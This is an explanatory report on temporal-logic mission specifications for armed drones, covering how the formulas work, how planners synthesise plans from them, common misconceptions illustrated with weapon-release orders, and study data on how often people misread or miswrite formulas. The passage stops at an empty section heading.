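# Whether commanders can correctly write and read temporal-logic mission specifications

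## What a temporal-logic mission specification is

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about time. Ordinary logic can express that a drone is inside a zone. Temporal logic can also express that the drone never enters the zone, that it eventually reaches a waypoint, or that it holds fire until somebody authorises an attack. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known temporal logic, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for checking computer programs. Roboticists later adopted it to tell machines what to do.

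A specification is a formal statement of the requirements a system's behaviour must meet. A temporal-logic mission specification is a formula stating what a drone or group of drones must and must not do during a mission. Software can then construct a plan that obeys the formula exactly, so errors in the formula carry over into the plan. Somebody has to write the formula, and in a military setting somebody with authority has to approve it. Whether commanders could do either reliably depends first on what the formulas mean.

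### Propositions, traces and operators

An LTL formula starts from propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each moment. The running example is an armed drone on a mission near a no-strike zone, with four propositions:

- z: the drone is inside the no-strike zone
- c: the drone's sensors show civilians
- a: an authorisation to engage is in force
- r: the drone releases a weapon

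A trace is one possible course of events, written as a sequence of moments with the propositions true at each. In the trace { } {c} {a} {a, r} { }, no proposition is true at first, then civilians come into view, then an authorisation arrives, then the drone releases a weapon under that authorisation, and finally no proposition is true. Traces in standard LTL never end, so this report treats the last moment shown as repeating forever. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who carried out the first study of how people misunderstand LTL, used the same convention in their test questions.

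Formulas combine propositions using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to time. Each formula below applies from the first moment of the trace.

| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬z (always) | At every moment the drone is outside the zone | { } {c} { } | { } {z} { } |
| F r (eventually) | The drone releases a weapon at least once | { } {a} {a, r} { } | {c} {a} { } |
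| X c (next) | Civilians are in view at the second moment | { } {c} { } | {c} { } { } |
| (¬r) U a (until) | An authorisation comes at some moment, and there is no release before it | { } {c} {a} {a, r} { } | { } {c} { } |
| (¬r) W a (weak until) | There is no release before an authorisation, which may never come | { } {c} { } | { } {r} {a} { } |

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues define the first four operators exactly in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. With moments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, G p holds if p is true at every moment, F p if p is true at some moment, and X p if p is true at moment 1. The formula p U q holds if q is true at some moment and p is true at every moment before it. Weak until, p W q, holds if p U q holds or if p is true at every moment.

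These definitions settle points that the English words leave open. "Eventually" includes the present moment. "Until" allows p to be either true or false from moment j onwards. Operators can also be nested. If w stands for "the drone is at waypoint w", the formula G F w requires that at every moment the drone is at the waypoint or will be there later, so it must be there infinitely often.

### From an order to a formula

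The example's two central standing orders are "Never enter the zone", written G ¬z, and "No release until authorised", written (¬r) W a. The second order needs weak until (W) because it does not imply that headquarters will ever authorise release. With strong until (U), a mission that received no authorisation would violate the specification even if the drone never released a weapon.

The two formulas joined by "and" allow the trace { } {c} {a} {a, r} { }. They also allow some traces that a commander might not expect. The trace {a} { } {r} { } satisfies (¬r) W a even though the authorisation lapses before the release, because the restriction ends permanently once a is first true. A commander who wants every release to fall under a current authorisation needs a different formula, G (r → a). Proposition c appears in neither standing order, so a release with civilians in view satisfies both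 if an authorisation has come first. Ruling that out requires another formula, G (c → ¬r). All of these formulas are prohibitions, so a drone that never leaves the ground satisfies them all.

Goals need their own formulas. In *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2014), Humphrey (then at the US Air Force Research Laboratory), Wolff and Topcu collected a set for surveillance missions. To send a drone to three waypoints in order, an operator might write F (w1 ∧ F (w2 ∧ F w3)). Humphrey and her co-authors point out that this formula allows an early visit to w2, so a drone that flies to w2, w1, w2 and then w3 satisfies it. Enforcing a strict order takes a longer formula, F w1 ∧ F w2 ∧ F w3 ∧ ((¬w2) U w1) ∧ ((¬w3) U w2). This still allows repeat visits, and excluding them takes another clause.

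Propositions also have to be tied to a map and a clock. In the same paper, drones move between points on a road network, the points are 1.5 km apart, and each step lasts 60 seconds. The proposition z, "inside a restricted zone", is true when a drone's position is one of the points in the zone. A formula such as G ¬z constrains only the road points and time steps. If a corner of the zone lay between two neighbouring points, a drone could cut across it without z becoming true, unless the modeller had allowed for the gap.

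### Finite traces and measured quantities

Because missions end, they suit LTLf, a variant of LTL that applies the same operators to finite traces. "Always" then means until the trace ends, and "eventually" means at some point before it ends. X p requires a next moment to exist, and a separate "weak next" operator removes that requirement. LTLf formulas can be much shorter than their LTL equivalents. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who, whenever she wants ice cream, must get to eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, one short LTLf formula is enough, while standard LTL needs an extra proposition for "melted" and a formula in four parts.

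The same formula can mean different things in LTL and LTLf. In LTL, G F w requires a drone to keep returning to w forever. In LTLf, it requires only that the drone be at w at the last moment, because no later visit is possible. An author therefore has to know which logic the planning software uses.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is related to LTL but describes measured quantities and has explicit time limits. If d is the distance in metres from the edge of the no-strike zone, the STL formula G[0,600] (d > 500) requires the drone to stay more than 500 metres away for the first 600 seconds. LTL as defined above has no such limits, so F r sets no deadline. Some authors add time limits to LTL, so the distinction between the two is not always sharp.

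### How synthesis turns a formula into a plan

Synthesis is the automatic construction of a plan or controller that satisfies a specification. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the standard method in four steps.

1. The software translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace moment by moment and changes state as it goes. It accepts an endless trace if the reading passes through certain "accepting" states again and again.
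2. It combines the automaton with a model of the drone, which lists the possible positions and the moves between them. Each state of the combined machine, the product automaton, records where the drone is and how far the formula has progressed.
3. It searches the product for a lasso, meaning a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting state.
4. It reads the lasso back as instructions for the drone.

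For (¬r) W a, the automaton needs two states, "waiting" and "authorised". While it is in "waiting", a moment with neither r nor a leaves it there, and a moment with a moves it to "authorised". A moment with r but not a has no transition, so the trace fails. Both states are accepting. The automaton for (¬r) U a is identical except that "waiting" is not accepting, so a trace that stays in "waiting" forever fails.

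Real drones move continuously and do not always end up where the controller sends them. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes how synthesis handles this. The software first builds a finite model of the continuous system and forms the product as before. It then treats the search as a game that the controller must win whatever the system does next. If the controller can win from the starting point, the resulting behaviour is guaranteed to satisfy the formula.

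Humphrey and her co-authors found plans another way, using a model checker. This is a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formula and produces a counterexample if it does not. They gave the checker the negation of the mission, which in effect stated that no plan could succeed, so the counterexample was a plan that did. For four drones on a five-by-five grid under the tightest separation rules they tried, one algorithm took 492 seconds and another less than 0.3 seconds.

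All these methods apply a formula whether or not its author understood it. Greenman and colleagues wrote in their 2022 study that there are "no safeguards" against this. Suppose an author wants the drone to stay out of the zone but writes F ¬z instead of G ¬z, thinking of a drone that ends up outside. A drone that takes off outside the zone satisfies F ¬z immediately, so every route is acceptable, and a planner that prefers short routes may send it straight across the zone. The software still reports success, because the plan does satisfy the formula.

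Synthesis fails visibly only when nothing can satisfy the formula. If the search finds no lasso, no strategy can guarantee the specification. This catches some errors by accident. For example, an author might write (¬r) U a where W was the right operator. If the model leaves authorisation to a human, no controller can guarantee that it will come, so synthesis fails. If the model treats authorisation as an event the plan can include, synthesis succeeds and returns a plan in which authorisation is given. Synthesis does not catch formulas that are too permissive, such as F ¬z, which are more dangerous for a weapon.

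### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system satisfies its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification expresses what its author or user wants. Software can do verification because the system model and the formula are both mathematical objects. Validation compares the formula with a person's intention, which no program can access directly.

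A synthesised plan passes verification by construction, at least relative to the model of the drone and its surroundings. This makes validation, which is checking that the formula is the right one, more important. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) observe in *STL* that researchers often claim people can validate a formal specification by reading it, but rarely test the claim. Their own experiment tested only validation. Participants had to judge whether a given set of STL constraints would keep a player out of harm in a game of capture the flag and let it complete its task.

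Neither check tests whether the propositions match the world. A drone that obeys G (c → ¬r) does not release its weapon when its sensors show civilians. If the sensors miss them, c is false and the formula permits the release.

### Who writes, who reads and who approves

One person could give the order, write the formula and check it, but a military organisation would probably divide the work. The commander gives an order in words. An author, who may be a staff officer, an engineer or translation software, turns the order into a formula. An approver, who may be the commander or someone acting for the commander, accepts the formula before the mission starts.

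Writing, reading and approving a specification require different skills. Greenman and colleagues tested writing (translating English into LTL) separately from reading (translating LTL into English), and they compare reading to reviewing somebody else's specification. An approver must read the formula correctly and also notice any behaviour that it permits but the commander would not. Dividing the work among different people creates another difficulty, because the commander may be unable to read the formula, and the author knows the commander's intention only through the words of the order.

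### How far temporal-logic missions are in use

Research on such missions for drones goes back to at least 2008, when Karaman and Frazzoli added LTL specifications to the problem of routing several drones. They said nobody had done this before. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, lists LTL among the tools researchers had applied to certifying pilotless aircraft. There is also some interest from the defence side. *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Task Specifications in Temporal Logics* (Pullum, Jha and Ewetz, 2024), which covers LTL and STL, was presented at MILCOM, a conference on military communications.

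The work has since moved from single drones to teams. Fawcett and Konidaris (2026), in *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic*, extend LTL to groups of different robots that must cooperate when each sees only part of the situation. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications*, combines seven requirements for a surveillance swarm into one formula. These include rotating drones in and out of service and covering a required share of the area. The evidence that the swarm satisfies the formula is a mathematical proof and numerical simulations.

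The most developed recent system is civilian, and is described in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote mission goals and operating rules in LTL for robots that fight fires and rescue casualties. In an 11-minute simulation of an accident at a chemical plant, 40 robots under one operator dealt with 41 tasks. The team also ran the system on real robots. In the simulation, the operator made 140 inputs through a control panel, most often to identify or confirm what the robots had detected, and did not work directly with the formulas.

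Armed forces want something close to this, though not necessarily through temporal logic. Edwards Air Force Base says the Air Force needs autonomous systems that execute high-level mission plans "with verifiable assurances" against an adversary. The most relevant public programme is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a $100 million prize challenge that the US Defense Innovation Unit opened with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in January 2026. The challenge is to build software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. In the announcement by DIU (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, asks for tools that let people command in plain language rather than by "programming behaviors". He adds that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing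 and why".

Some of the orders that the software must handle nevertheless have a temporal structure. One example in the guidance to industry, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports it, is an order to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This is a weak until, written hold W b, where b means that a threat has crossed the line. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two competitors in a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarm software planned to use OpenAI's technology to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. The orchestrator programme was still under way in November 2026, when Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the department would publish the results once the challenge was complete. Neither the January announcement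 nor the November report mentions temporal logic, and it is not public whether any competitor uses it internally.

There appears to be no public account of serving commanders writing temporal-logic formulas. Humphrey and her co-authors, who considered the field "in its infancy" at the time, assumed that drone operators would not know LTL and said that how operators should write specifications was an open question. If such formulas come to govern military missions, engineers or software will probably write them, while commanders supply the order and give approval. The skill most likely to matter for a commander is therefore recognising a wrong formula, or a wrong description of one, before approving it.

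## The mistakes people make with temporal operators

To recognise a wrong formula, an approver has to know the common errors. The fullest guide is a catalogue that Greenman and colleagues compiled from the answers of students and researchers in their 2022 study. In 2024 Greenman and colleagues added six entries, two of which concern only finite traces. The participants answered questions about a panel of coloured lights, or about the engine, door and headlight of a robotic locomotive. The military orders below illustrate the same errors using the armed drone.

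### Mistakes and misconceptions

A mistake is any wrong answer, whatever its cause. The person may have misread the question, ticked the wrong box or been tired. A misconception is a wrong idea of what an operator means, so it tends to produce the same wrong answer every time. A child who takes × for a plus sign will answer 7 to 4 × 3, but so may a child who was not paying attention. To tell misconceptions from other causes of mistakes, Greenman and colleagues asked some participants to explain their reasoning aloud.

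Authors will probably notice their own slips when they reread a formula, but they won't notice errors caused by a misconception. They read the formula with the same wrong idea they had when they wrote it, so it seems to match what they intended.

People can also write correct formulas while misunderstanding the operators. The formula ((¬r) U a) ∧ F a allows the same traces as (¬r) U a, because U already requires an authorisation to occur eventually. An author who adds F a may not know that, and may get the next formula wrong.

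In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues turned the catalogue into rewrite rules. Each rule changes a correct formula into the wrong one that a particular misconception would produce, for example by replacing G p with p. Their online tutor uses these wrong formulas as incorrect options in multiple-choice questions. It names a learner's probable misconception only after at least five wrong answers, because fewer could be slips.

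The catalogue is probably incomplete. Its compilers do not claim to have found every misconception, and they left many wrong answers in the 2024 study unclassified. A study of a related logic offers similar evidence. In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rules that turn students' wrong formulas into right ones, and used a program to check each rule. The rules accounted for 84% of the errors in propositional logic but only 36% of those in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can describe several possible futures at once. Errors about time may be more varied than errors about "and" and "or", although the search may also have missed some rules.

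### Missing "always" and missing "eventually"

The most common error in writing formulas is to leave out G ("always"), which the catalogue lists as Implicit G. Suppose the order is "Once civilians are seen, never release again". The intended formula is G(c → G ¬r), which means that whenever civilians are in view, the drone must not release a weapon then or later. An author who assumes the second "always" is implied writes G(c → ¬r), which forbids release only while civilians are in view. Only this mistaken formula allows the trace {c} { } {r} { }, in which civilians appear and move out of view before the drone releases a weapon.

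Leaving out the outer G weakens the rule even more. The formula c → G ¬r restricts weapon release only if civilians are in view when the mission starts. The trace { } {c, r} { } therefore satisfies it, although the drone releases a weapon with civilians in view.

Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, describe a real error by someone learning Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. Asked to state that a protected file is never sent to the trash, the learner wrote only that no protected file is in the trash, which without "always" applies only to the first moment. The equivalent error for the drone is writing ¬z instead of G ¬z, because any drone that takes off outside the no-strike zone satisfies ¬z. The learner's next attempt was correct, but the exercise website shows learners a counterexample when they go wrong, which it can do because it stores the correct answer,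 and a new mission has no stored answer.

Readers more often make the opposite error and read in a G that is not there. In the 2022 study, Greenman and colleagues asked for an English translation of a formula of the form p → X X X p, which concerns only the first moment and the fourth. Several participants, including researchers, described a rule that applied at every moment. If one person writes a formula and leaves out the G, and the person approving it reads one in, they will agree on what the order means in English and neither will notice that the formula is weaker than the order they intended.

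A less common misconception, called Cycle G, is that G applies its contents once, skips the moments they mention, and then applies them again. Suppose t means that the drone transmits its position, and the order is to transmit at the first moment, stay silent at the second, and keep alternating. One correct formula is t ∧ G(t → X ¬t) ∧ G(¬t → X t). Someone with this misconception might write G(t ∧ X ¬t), which no trace can satisfy because it requires the drone to both transmit and stay silent at the second moment. The evidence for this misconception is thin, since only two people in the 2024 study made the error.

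People also leave out F, a mistake called Implicit F. The order "Visit waypoint w" is written F w, whereas w on its own requires the drone to be at the waypoint at the first moment. The trace { } {w} { } satisfies F w but not w.

### "Exactly once" and the over-strong "eventually"

Suppose a commander gives a drone the order "Release exactly once". Many people would write this as F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which means that at some moment the drone releases a weapon and from the next moment onwards it never does so again. This formula allows any number of releases before the last. For example, the trace {r} {r} {r} { } satisfies it, because F requires only one suitable moment, and the third release is suitable because none follows it. The mistake is easy to miss because each part of the formula sounds right.

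The correct formula is (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r). The second bracket describes a release with none after it, and "(¬r) U" forbids any release before that one, so there must be exactly one release.

The underlying belief is that F picks out the first moment at which its contents become true. Greenman and colleagues found this belief among both students and researchers, in answers about a red light that is on "in exactly one state". They also found it in a published robotics paper and in research talks. The 2024 catalogue has a separate entry, Implicit Prefix, for formulas that describe the end of a trace correctly but leave its beginning unconstrained. Humphrey and her co-authors' shorter formula for visiting three waypoints in order also leaves the beginning unconstrained.

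Some students saw that the beginning needed a restriction but attached it wrongly. For the drone, their answer would be ((¬r) U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r). The two halves need not refer to the same release, and the second half is true if there is any moment without a release. The trace {r} {r} { }, which has two releases, therefore satisfies the whole formula.

Greenman and colleagues suggest that designers of new temporal languages add a version of "eventually" that commits to the first matching moment. With such an operator, the natural way to write "exactly once" would be correct.

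### "Until"

The English word "until" can mean either U or W, and people confuse the two (Weak U). For example, the standing order "No release until authorised" should be written (¬r) W a. Writing (¬r) U a instead requires authorisation to happen eventually, which rules out the harmless trace { } {c} { }, where nothing is authorised or released.

The opposite confusion causes trouble when the commander does want the awaited event to happen. The order "Go to waypoint w, and stay out of the zone until you get there" translates to (¬z) U w. If the author writes (¬z) W w, or the approver reads U as W, a drone that circles at a safe distance for the whole mission appears to comply.

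Another false belief is that U requires the first condition to end when the second begins (Exclusive U). The English word "until" suggests this only in some sentences. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination with a robot that will not leave the dock until its battery is full. Most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but few would expect the second robot to leave at the exact moment its battery is full.

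An author who thinks that ¬r has to end when a begins would write the order "Hold fire until authorised, then release" as (¬r) U a. But the trace { } {a} { } satisfies this formula without any release. If a release under authorisation is compulsory, the formula should be (¬r) U (a ∧ r). An approver with the same belief will read the restriction (¬r) U a as a command for the drone to fire as soon as the authorisation arrives.

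Some people write "No release until authorised" as (G ¬r) U a, with a G inside the "until". They expect G to cover only the period before the authorisation, but G always extends to the end of the trace. If no authorisation is in force at the first moment, G ¬r has to be true then, which forbids the drone from ever releasing a weapon. The trace { } {a} {a, r} { } satisfies (¬r) W a but violates (G ¬r) U a. The 2024 catalogue calls this error Trace-Split U, because the formula would be right if its two halves applied to separate parts of the trace.

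The same formula also places no restriction on releases if an authorisation is in force at the first moment, because there is no earlier moment at which G ¬r has to be true. This is easy to miss. Greenman and colleagues describe a formula of the same form, G(Red) U (not Red), as unsatisfiable, but under their own definitions it is true whenever the red light is off at the first moment.

Even the correct formula (¬r) W a allows a release after headquarters has withdrawn its authorisation, as in the trace {a} { } {r} { }. The formula G(r → a) forbids this and everything that (¬r) W a forbids, so it can replace the weaker formula. But it works only if a means that an authorisation is in force. If a is true only at the moment the message arrives, G(r → a) allows release only at that moment. A specification built on messages needs another proposition v, "headquarters withdraws its authorisation",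 and the formula ((¬r) W a) ∧ G(v → ((¬r) W a)), which blocks release after each withdrawal until a new authorisation arrives.

### The right condition at the wrong moment

In English, "and" often means "and then". In LTL, p ∧ q requires both parts to be true at the same moment. Let m mean that the drone broadcasts a warning, and suppose the order is "Give a warning and then release". If the release should come at the next moment, the formula is F(m ∧ X r). An author who carries over the English meaning of "and" writes F(m ∧ r). The trace {m, r} { } satisfies this mistaken formula but gives people on the ground no time to react. The trace the commander wanted, {m} {r} { }, violates it.

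Participants in the 2022 study made the same error with "if … then", reading p → q as if q applied one moment later than p. PSL, a specification language for hardware, has a separate operator with that meaning. Greenman and colleagues say their results support having this operator, and suggest that "and" needs a similar one.

Misplaced brackets can also make a condition apply from the wrong moment. Let h mean that the drone is at its home base. The order "Hold fire until authorised, and after that return to base" is written (¬r) U (a ∧ F h), which requires the drone to be at base at or after the moment of authorisation. In the mistaken formula ((¬r) U a) ∧ F h, F h counts from the start of the mission, so a drone that takes off from its base satisfies it immediately. The trace {h} {a} { } satisfies the mistaken formula although the drone never comes back.

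The catalogue's label for these errors is Bad State Index. A separate label, Spreading X, covers the mistaken belief that X X X p describes a stretch of moments rather than only the fourth. For example, the intended formula for "the drone must not stay in the zone for three moments in a row" is G ¬(z ∧ X z ∧ X X z). Beginners tended to write the equivalent of G ¬(X X X z), which bans the drone from the zone from the fourth moment onwards and places no restriction on the first three. The trace {z} {z} {z} { } satisfies this formula but violates the intended one. Greenman and colleagues had not expected this misconception, and they suggest that experts overlook it.

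### The last moment of a finite mission

At the last moment of an LTLf trace, X p is always false and weak next (written N p below) is always true, so neither operator is a safe default.

Let o mean that the drone observes the target, and suppose the order is "After every release, observe the target at the next moment". G(r → X o) does not allow a mission to end on a release, but G(r → N o) does. The finite trace {a} {a, r} satisfies the version with N, so a drone could fire at the last moment without observing the target afterwards.

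In other formulas X is too strict. If the planning software uses LTLf, the correct LTL formula for a single release, (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), rules out a release at the last moment, and the author has to replace X with N. The order "Whenever you transmit, be silent at the next moment and transmit again at the one after" causes a worse problem. Written as G(t → X(¬t ∧ X t)), it requires another transmission two moments after each one, so no finite mission that includes a transmission can satisfy it. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a description of a formula of this form, one respondent correctly described the pattern but added that the trace must have at least three states, when in fact no finite length is enough.

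People make a similar mistake with negation. In LTL, ¬X r and X ¬r are equivalent. In LTLf, X ¬r requires a second moment without a release, while ¬X r is also true if the mission ends after the first moment. Some respondents read a formula of the form ¬X r as guaranteeing a second moment.

### Operators named after everyday words

Some languages replace the letters G, F and X with English words. The words make formulas look readable, but they also carry their ordinary meanings. Electrum, which adds LTL to Alloy, used "after" for X. The operator takes one formula, so "after a" means that a is true at the next moment. In English, "after" joins two events, and some students used it that way. To describe a blinking red light, one student wrote that the light is on "after" it is off.

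Electrum did not report an error, because it inserted an "and" between any two terms separated only by a space. Suppose an author writes "eventually (r after a)" to mean that the drone's release follows an authorisation. Under Electrum's rule this becomes F(r ∧ X a), in which the release comes first and the authorisation follows. The trace {r} {a} { } satisfies it. If the release should come at the moment after the authorisation, the intended formula is F(a ∧ X r).

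Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator next_state in their later teaching and in the last round of their study, and their data suggest that this helped. Forge, a teaching-oriented relative of Alloy, adopted the new name because of the same confusion, according to its *Addendum for Alloy Users*. The researchers also raised the problem with the board that oversees Alloy. The board agreed that Alloy would in future insert the hidden "and" only at line breaks, so that a phrase such as "r after a" would produce an error message.

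It is unclear whether Alloy's developers have made that change. Alloy's language reference, *Lexical Issues*, still treated line breaks the same as spaces in January 2026, and it still lists "after" as an operator that takes one formula. AlloyTools' *Alloy 6.2.0 released!* does not list the change among the main features either. The reference may lag behind the software.

Words of ordinary logic cause trouble as well. Killich and colleagues give the example of "only if", which students often translate with the arrow reversed. "Release only if authorised" is G(r → a). The reversed formula, G(a → r), requires the drone to fire whenever it is authorised and allows it to fire when it is not. The trace {r} { } satisfies the reversed formula and violates the intended one.

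### What the errors do to a mission

In practice, a commander needs to know whether an error permits too much, forbids too much or makes the mission impossible, so the table sorts the main examples by these effects.

| Effect | Order | Intended formula | Mistaken formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits too much | Once civilians are seen, never release again | G(c → G ¬r) | G(c → ¬r) |
| Permits too much | Release exactly once | (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) |
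| Permits too much | Release only under a current authorisation | G(r → a) | (¬r) W a |
| Permits too much | Hold fire until authorised, then return to base | (¬r) U (a ∧ F h) | ((¬r) U a) ∧ F h |
| Forbids too much | No release until authorised | (¬r) W a | (¬r) U a |
| Forbids too much | No release until authorised | (¬r) W a | (G ¬r) U a |
| Permits and forbids too much | Give a warning and then release | F(m ∧ X r) | F(m ∧ r) |
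| Permits and forbids too much | Release only if authorised | G(r → a) | G(a → r) |
| Impossible | Transmit at every other moment | t ∧ G(t → X ¬t) ∧ G(¬t → X t) | G(t ∧ X ¬t) |
| Impossible if the drone starts elsewhere | Visit waypoint w | F w | w |

The same misconception can make a specification too strict or too permissive, depending on where the operator is missing. Leaving out F makes the order to visit a waypoint too strict, and usually impossible to satisfy. The order "If civilians appear at any point in the mission, do not release at all" is written (F c) → G ¬r. Without the F it becomes c → G ¬r, which is too permissive because the ban applies only if civilians are in view at the first moment. A stricter condition to the left of the arrow makes the rule apply less often.

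The effect can also depend on the rest of the specification. On its own, (G ¬r) U a lets the drone fly a mission without firing. Adding an order to strike, F r, makes the specification contradictory unless an authorisation is in force from the start. Synthesis would then fail, which would at least alert the author.

Wrong formulas often allow behaviour they should forbid and also forbid behaviour they should allow. Jovanovic and Sullivan sorted 6,269 temporal-logic formulas that novices submitted in Alloy, of which 3,594 were well formed but wrong. About half of the wrong formulas (1,831) had both faults, 1,015 were only too permissive, and 748 were only too strict. In total, 79% allowed behaviour that the requirement ruled out. Some of the errors concerned Alloy's logic of sets rather than time, and one person could submit many versions of the same answer. Formulas with both faults are awkward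 to repair, because an author who notices that a drone refuses a legitimate task may loosen the formula without fixing the part that is too permissive.

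## How often people misread and miswrite formulas

The catalogue lists the errors to expect but not how often people make them. The best figures come from the two studies behind it, and they depend heavily on the task. In their 2022 study, Greenman and colleagues tested reading, writing and trace matching. In a reading question, an acceptable answer for the formula ¬F ¬p is "p is always true". In a writing question, "p holds after one or more steps" becomes X F p. Trace matching means deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. Few people would do this as a job in itself, but reading and writing both rely on it.

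The study grew out of a mistake at a research talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made it while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL.

### Students and researchers, 2020 to 2022

The study ran in four rounds, three of them with students from the same applied-logic course at a private US university. In the first round, in spring 2020, 90 students answered questions and wrote new ones in Quizius, a system that prioritises questions people disagree on. They produced 177 questions and nearly 1,800 answers. Greenman and colleagues used these to draft a list of misconceptions and choose questions for the later rounds, but they gave no overall error rate for the first round.

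In spring 2021, after four lectures, a lab session and two assignments, 57 students answered nine trace-matching questions, five reading questions and five writing questions. That summer, 29 researchers each answered nine questions drawn at random from the same pool. All had encountered LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. In spring 2022, 11 students answered a full set of 19 questions while explaining their reasoning on a video call.

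Students wrote the wrong formula 47% of the time in both of these later rounds, and the researchers did so 28% of the time. Both groups made fewer errors when reading. The students misread 23% of formulas in 2021 and 24% in 2022, and the researchers misread 15%. The study reports trace-matching errors only as counts, which come to 12% and 14% of the students' answers and 3% of the researchers'.

These figures are all shares of answers, and the share of people who hold a particular false belief can be much higher. For example, half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11, confused U with W.

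The figures for researchers come from only 58 written formulas and 87 English translations. With so few answers, the true rate of writing errors among such researchers could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

### How strict the grading was

The students wrote their formulas in Electrum, so software could check them. The software accepted any formula that allowed the same traces as the model answer. The 29 researchers could use any LTL notation, and Greenman and colleagues graded those formulas and all the English answers by hand.

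Two team members also sorted the wrong answers by misconception. They wrote a guide, revised it over eight practice rounds, and then independently labelled the same 28 formulas. Their agreement was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One then labelled the remaining formulas, and the other spot-checked the labels.

The reading scores probably overstate how well people understood the formulas. Someone can correctly translate "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without showing what they think "until" means. Greenman and colleagues added the trace-matching questions partly for this reason. An approver who can repeat a formula in English may likewise misunderstand what it permits.

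The writing scores may be slightly too low, because some of the English statements had a second reasonable reading. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it switches from off to on. Of the 285 formulas the 57 students wrote, 18 were right under a reading the question-setters had not intended. Even if all 18 were marked as errors, they would account for only about six of the 47 percentage points.

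### Novices and experts in the 2024 study

In 2024 Greenman and colleagues published results for three more populations. Students on an embedded-systems course at a private US university were the least prepared. Thirty-one students answered a short questionnaire after reading a textbook but before any lecture on LTL, and 66% of their formulas were wrong. After the lecture, 24 students answered the full questionnaire, and 63% of their formulas were wrong.

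The most expert participants were 24 people who had attended a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics in artificial intelligence, or who probably worked with someone who had. Eleven of them said they were knowledgeable about LTLf. Even so, 34% of the group's formulas were wrong.

That figure needs careful interpretation. The organisers allowed 15 minutes for the questionnaire, and although 14 people finished it later, some may have rushed. Each writing question also asked for a formula in both LTL and LTLf, so one false belief could produce two wrong answers. Four people made the "exactly once" error in both logics, which accounts for eight of the 32 wrong formulas.

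The third population was students taking an elective course on self-programming agents at a UK university, in 2023 and again in 2024. The table shows the share of wrong answers for every group in the two studies with available rates.

| Group | Logic tested | Trace matching | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, US, 2021 | LTL | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | LTL | 3% | 15% | 28% |
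| 11 logic students, US, 2022 | LTL | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before the lecture | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students of self-programming agents, UK, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of self-programming agents, UK, 2024 | LTL and LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |

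The number and difficulty of the questions varied, so small differences between rows mean little. In every row, however, people made the fewest errors in trace matching and the most in writing.

### Groups that did well

The strongest evidence that people can learn LTL comes from the UK class of 2023. Before the finite-trace questionnaire, these students had one lecture on standard LTL and answered the 2022 study's questionnaire as homework. They got 92% of the answers right. The 57 US students got about three-quarters of essentially the same questions right after four lectures.

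The 92% covers all three skills together, and Greenman and colleagues do not break it down. Even if every error had been on the five writing questions, the UK students would have got about 30% of those wrong, which is still better than the US students did on writing. Lecture time cannot explain the difference. The UK students were in the final year of a computer science degree or taking a master's, and had chosen a course on synthesis and planning, so they may have been unusually well prepared or motivated.

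The same class did less well once finite traces were included, getting 21% of its formulas wrong on the questionnaire that covered both logics. Some of those errors came from the special rules for the last moment of a finite trace, but four students also made the "exactly once" error in standard LTL.

In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without any training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to express questions in LTLf about a software agent's behaviour, and they understood the results. Some had trouble with constraints, and the most common complaint was about the number of options. This is good evidence that untrained people can use temporal logic through a well-designed interface, but it does not show that they could write a formula unaided or spot an error in somebody else's.

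### Does training help?

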